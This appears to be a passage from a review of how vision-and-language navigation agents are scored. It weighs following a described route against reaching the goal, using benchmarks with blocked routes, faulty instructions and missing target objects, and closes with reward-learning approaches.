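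The argument from danger supports avoiding particular places more than it supports staying close to a route. Suppose a safe route is 40 m long with a point every 2 m, and a robot follows it exactly except at one point, where it steps 2 m to the side and into the collapse zone. If it still reaches the goal, its nDTW and SDTW are both 0.97. A path measure averages over the whole walk, so the one mistake that the speaker chose the route to prevent barely lowers the score.

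### Reasons to go by the goal

Most directions are a means of getting somewhere. A visitor who asks the way to the station can take a quicker street without wronging the person who gave the directions. If the described route is blocked, there is no benefit in insisting on it.

In *Navigating Beyond Instructions*, Hong, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested agents on blocked routes. They removed one, two or three links from R2R paths, always leaving another way to the goal, and used an image generator to edit the photographs to show an obstacle such as a suitcase, a sofa or a dog. They didn't change the instructions. The average path grew from 6 viewpoints to about 8 with one link blocked, and to 11 with three. Success rates for established agents such as DUET dropped by 30%.

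Hong and colleagues conclude that these agents "rigidly follow instructions". That may be true, but an agent that gets lost when the instructions stop matching the building would fail just as often. The agents' training had also included no blocked links. A method designed for obstructions, which included training on blocked routes, raised the success rate on the new test by 23%, to 67%.

The new reference path is a compromise between following the route and serving its purpose. It follows the described route to the obstacle, takes the shortest way round, and rejoins the route on the other side, even when the detour crosses a later part of the route and the agent could simply continue from there. Hong and colleagues reason that an agent away from the described route has few clues for matching its position to the text, so it should get round the obstacle before trying to follow the instructions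 again. An agent that recognised the later part of the route and continued from there would save time but score lower on nDTW.

Anderson and colleagues noticed that R2R's instruction writers sometimes confused left and right, and that a reader could recover if the instructions mentioned enough visible things.

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) showed in *Should Robots be Obedient?* that when people give imperfect orders, a robot that infers their preferences and acts on them can always do better than one that follows orders literally. But the robot performs worse if it misjudges what people care about or how often they make mistakes. The paper suggests that robots should decide intelligently when to obey, but err on the side of obedience. For navigation, this favours keeping to the instructed route, even if the agent finds a slightly shorter one, unless it has good evidence that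 the instructed route is blocked or mistaken.

### Three jobs a route phrase can do

A phrase about the route may help the agent find the destination ("go past the sofa"), set a constraint ("don't go through the nursery"), or form part of the task ("check each room on the way"). An agent that already knows where the destination is can ignore the first kind of phrase without any loss, but not the other two.

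The same words can serve any of these purposes. On the nine-point grid, the kitchen is at the middle of the top row, the nursery at the middle of the bottom row, a hall in the centre and the bedroom at the goal. The instruction is "Go through the kitchen to the bedroom", and the reference path again runs up the left side, across the top and down the right. Agent A walks straight through the nursery. Agent B follows the reference path. Agent F goes up to the middle row, crosses the hall and comes down to the bedroom.

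The speaker may have mentioned the kitchen because it is on the way they usually go, because a baby is asleep in the nursery, or because they want the agent to check that the oven is off. The first three rows below give the marks each agent deserves in each case, if entering the nursery counts as failure and the oven and the bedroom are worth half a mark each:

| Reason or measure | A: through the nursery | F: through the hall | B: through the kitchen |
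| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Usual way to the bedroom | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Baby asleep in the nursery | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Oven needs checking | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Success | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| SPL | 1 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| nDTW and SDTW | 0.47 | 0.75 | 1 |

The speaker's reason for giving the route changes the score each agent deserves, but not the score it gets from any of the measures. If the kitchen was mentioned only to help the agent find its way, success is the right measure. If the nursery was off limits, the path measures rank the agents sensibly, but they still give A almost half marks even though it woke the baby, and they take a quarter off F's score for no good reason. If the speaker wanted the agent to look at the oven, F did no better than A, although its path score is much higher. In that case B deserves its perfect score only if it looked at the oven, which no path measure checks.

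B deserves full marks whatever the speaker meant, so an agent that doesn't know why the speaker chose a route has good reason to follow it. This is a weaker reason for a scorer to deduct points from F, which did everything the speaker wanted in two of the three cases.

The wording of a phrase doesn't reliably show whether it constrains the route or only helps the follower find the way. One speaker in RxR tells the follower to head towards a marble staircase "but don't head up the stairs and don't exit the room", and then to turn left to a kitchen. The speaker is almost certainly just marking the place to turn, but a program that searched for "don't" would record a constraint.

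Some agents avoid the problem by treating every phrase alike. *LG-VLN* (2026) divides an instruction into parts and turns the objects, places and directions in each part into conditions. The agent must meet all the conditions of one part before starting the next. To have gone through a room, for example, it must enter, spend time inside and leave. This strictness suits "check the kitchen", but a literal reading of "go past the sofa" would hold up the agent if someone had moved the sofa.

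### What researchers asked the speakers to write

The task in R2R was only to reach the goal, so neither the workers who wrote the instructions nor the people who later tested them had any reason to treat the route as required. The testers walked 11.9 m on average, while the shortest routes averaged 9.9 m. A path measure on R2R therefore rewards something the writers did not ask for, although the harm is small because the described route is also the shortest.

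R4R has a more serious problem, because Jain and colleagues made each of its instructions by joining two from R2R. Each writer wanted the follower to reach the end of their own route, so a score based on both goals would check whether the agent reached the two endpoints in order. Success rate checks only the second endpoint, so an agent can skip the first and still succeed. CLS and nDTW go beyond the writers' goals by also deducting points when the agent leaves the route between the endpoints.

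RxR gives path measures better support, because Ku and colleagues asked speakers to help followers stay on the path, and they seem to have done so. In a sample of instructions for 25 paths, 84% of those in US English contained a remark that lets followers check their position, such as "you are in the balcony area", compared with 8% in R2R. But these remarks help followers without ordering them to do anything, and followers still only had to stop near the goal to pass.

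Ku and colleagues also treated the followers' own paths as correct when they trained agents. They point out that a follower may leave the original route because an instruction has more than one correct reading. Agents trained on the followers' paths alone had an SDTW of 18.5% in English, 22.7% in Hindi and 22.0% in Telugu, compared with 20.3%, 19.7% and 22.7% for agents trained on the original routes. The two sets were about equally useful for training, and using both gave the best results in all three languages. When they scored agents, however, they counted only the original route as correct.

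Neither dataset can settle whether the route or its purpose should count, because a program chose the routes and the speakers had no reasons of their own for them. Someone might send an agent through the kitchen to avoid a sleeping baby or to check the oven, but the recordings contain no such reason for an agent to respect or ignore.

### When the instruction is wrong

The difference between following an instruction's wording and serving its purpose is clearer when the instruction contains mistakes. In *Mind the Error! Detection and Localization of Instruction Errors in Vision-and-Language Navigation*, Taioli, Rosa and colleagues (2024) put mistakes into R2R-CE instructions without moving the goals. They replaced direction words with their opposites, rooms with other rooms that are often next door, and objects with others found in the same kind of room, because people plausibly make such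 mistakes when they describe a building from memory.

In one example, the correct instruction tells the agent to leave a bathroom, go right, turn left at a big clock and wait by a bed. After the researchers changed "right" to "left", the agent went left and stopped in the wrong place, although it had never passed a clock. It could have realized from the missing clock that something was wrong. A phrase meant only to describe the route can also help the agent notice a mistake elsewhere in the instruction.

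Taioli and colleagues measured how much the errors hurt BEVBert, then the leading agent, and trained a separate program to detect faulty instructions by comparing the text with what the agent had seen. The last column gives the chance that the detector finds a random faulty instruction more suspicious than a random correct one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing:

| Error | Changes per instruction | Relative fall in success rate | Detection score |
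| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direction | 1 | 19% | 0.58 |
| Room | 1 | 7% | 0.80 |
| Object | 1 | 8% | 0.74 |
| Room and object | 2 | 11% | 0.91 |
| All three | 3 | 31% | 0.94 |

Wrong directions did the most damage and were the hardest to detect. Wrong objects may matter less partly because an agent that waits by the sofa instead of the chair in the same room may still be within the 3 m success radius around the goal.

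When an instruction says "left" by mistake, path fidelity would reward following the speaker's purpose. The reference path is the one the speaker meant, so an agent that turns left loses points on nDTW as well as on success. Path measures are usually taken to reward following the wording and goal measures to reward fulfilling the intention, but this contrast holds only when the wording is correct.

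An agent can also do well on this test by paying little attention to direction words. VLN-BERT relied very little on "left" and "right" in the tests by Hahn and colleagues, so it would appear very good at working out what a speaker meant despite mistakes. Resistance to errors shows understanding only if the same agent also changes direction when a correct instruction tells it to, as in the fork test by Sun and colleagues.

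Some real instructions are wrong too. The detector flagged 25 of 1,839 validation episodes in R2R-CE, and the researchers confirmed mistakes in 8 of them. In RxR-CE it flagged 118 of 3,669 episodes, and 10 of those had a problem with the directions, an object, the goal or the 3D scan. The researchers checked only the flagged episodes, so these are minimum counts. Both are well under 1% of the episodes in their dataset, too few to change most comparisons between agents.

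An agent that suspects a mistake in its instructions can ask the user. *I2EDL* (2024) looks for errors during the walk and asks the user about the suspicious part of the instruction, which worked better than asking at random moments. Constant questions would annoy the user, so the approach depends on good detection, and detection was weakest for the direction errors that do the most harm.

### When the target isn't there

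An instruction that contains a wrong turn can still have a valid goal. In *VLN-NF*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied instructions whose goal doesn't exist, such as a request for a plate from the kitchen when the plate is in the lounge. They cite a psychological study in which people misremembered an object's location about once in seven trials. They took an existing set of instructions that describe a target object and had a language model replace each target with something plausible but absent from the room. Another model checked the photographs to confirm that the new object was absent. The agent should go to the room, search it and report that the object isn't there.

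Ordinary success can't score this, since there is no right place to stop. Path fidelity can score the walk to the room but not the search, because many search routes are equally reasonable. Su and colleagues therefore defined a new measure:

$$\text{REV-SPL} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} S^r_i\, S^d_i\, C_i\,\frac{\ell_i}{\max(p_i, \ell_i)}\,\min\left(1, \frac{p_i}{\ell_i}\right).$$

$S^r_i$ is 1 if the agent reached the right room, and $S^d_i$ is 1 if it correctly decided whether the object was there. $C_i$ is the share of the room's objects that came into view. $p_i$ is the distance the agent walked while searching, and $\ell_i$ is the length of a reference search. The score halves if the agent walks twice as far as the reference search or half as far.

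The penalty for short searches discourages agents from giving up at the door. But an agent scores 0 if it sees the whole room from the doorway and correctly reports, without taking another step, that the plate isn't there. This measure also depends on a recorded way of doing the job, so an agent can lose points for using a better one.

The best agent scored only 6.1 out of 100. It first finds the room and then searches it with the help of general-purpose models. A conventionally trained agent scored 4.2, and two agents based on language models scored 1.0 and 1.5. Agents tended to give up too early when "not found" was simply added to their possible answers and they were trained on example searches.

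Even this test is literal in one respect, because the right answer depends only on the room that the instruction names. A helpful person who found no plate in the kitchen might look in the lounge, but the test would mark an agent wrong if it did so and reported finding the plate.

### A path to copy, or evidence of what someone wants

These disagreements about scoring reflect two views of what an instruction is. Francis and colleagues define VLN as a planning problem whose solution the speaker has already found and put into words, so the agent's job is to reproduce that solution. Their broader definition, which covers other tasks that combine vision, language and action, allows any solution that satisfies the task, so the agent could pass the kitchen island on either side.

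In *From Language to Goals*, Fu, Korattikara and colleagues (2019) treat an instruction as evidence of a reward, a score for how good each situation is. For "go to the fruit bowl", the reward could be little more than a fruit bowl detector. The right actions differ from house to house, but the same detector works in every house, and the agent can plan its own route to a high reward.

They used inverse reinforcement learning, which works backwards from good behaviour to the reward that would explain it. The method assumes that a demonstrated path $\tau$ becomes more likely as its total reward $r$ increases, given a command $L$:

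$$p(\tau \mid L) \propto e^{r(\tau, L)}.$$

The program starts with a guess at the reward and works out how an agent would behave under it. It then raises the reward for situations and actions that occur more often in the demonstrations than in that behaviour, lowers it for those that occur less often, and repeats. Fu and colleagues compared this method with training an agent to copy the best actions directly. The tasks were to go to an object or room, or to carry an object somewhere:

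| Method | Training tasks | New tasks in the same houses | New houses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copying actions | 40.3% | 19.6% | 8.5% |
| Learning a reward | 66.9% | 51.9% | 36.4% |

The learned reward carried over to new houses far better, but these success rates assume a planner with complete knowledge of each house. When an agent had to learn its way around new houses by trial and error, it succeeded only 8.0% of the time with the same rewards, or 14.9% with extra hints computed from the house plan.

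The comparison also provides little evidence about routes, because Fu and colleagues deliberately left out step-by-step directions, which would have told the agent how to act and removed the need to plan. They note that commands naming only a goal are especially hard for agents that copy actions. Zhou and Small (2020), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Goals*, did learn rewards from R2R's instructions, and their method outperformed several others by a wide margin. But R2R's routes are the shortest paths to their goals, so a reward for reaching the goal alone would explain most of them.

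A reward can score the route as well as the goal, for example with a large penalty for entering the nursery or a bonus for checking the oven. The form that Fu and colleagues used depends only on the agent's current view, its action and the command, so it could represent the nursery penalty but could not keep track of which rooms the agent had already checked. With some memory added, a reward could represent all three jobs of a route phrase. The agent would still need some way to learn which job each phrase was doing.

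### Scoring the route and the goal together

SDTW scores any walk that misses the goal as zero, but leaving the route only lowers the score of a walk that reaches it. Agent A walks through the nursery and still scores 0.47. This is reasonable for a parcel delivery. It is wrong for a tour of the top floor, which scores zero if it ends 4 m short, and for a walk that must avoid a collapse zone, since an agent could cross the zone and still score above zero.

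Reporting success and nDTW separately gives more information than combining them into one score, but readers must still decide how much each should count. Like navigation error or nDTW alone, the two together can't distinguish a forbidden route from a harmless alternative.

Scoring constraints separately would solve that problem. In *VLAN*, a drone or four-legged robot succeeds only if it reaches the goal without a collision, and Hu and colleagues also report the two results separately. A model's written guidance succeeds only if it meets every requirement that applies to the user. If a route is blocked for that user, the right response is to stop or find another way, so guidance that reaches the goal by violating a requirement earns no credit.

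Such marks take a lot of work to produce. Hu and colleagues labelled the routes by hand for each type of user, and 20,000 routes for five types come to 100,000 labels. Labelling whole instructions takes less work. *EmbodiedWorld-200K* separates descriptions of a movement from instructions that only name a destination, such as "Head to the line of trees." A scorer can safely ignore the route for the second kind. But an instruction like "Go through the kitchen to the bedroom" names both a route and a destination, so it needs a label for each phrase.

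More labelling could not recover the speakers' reasons for the routes in R2R and RxR, because the speakers had none. Researchers would need to collect new instructions from people who have a reason for the route, such as keeping a robot away from a sleeping child, and record that reason with the instructions. They could then give an agent only the instructions and score it on how well it did what the speaker wanted.
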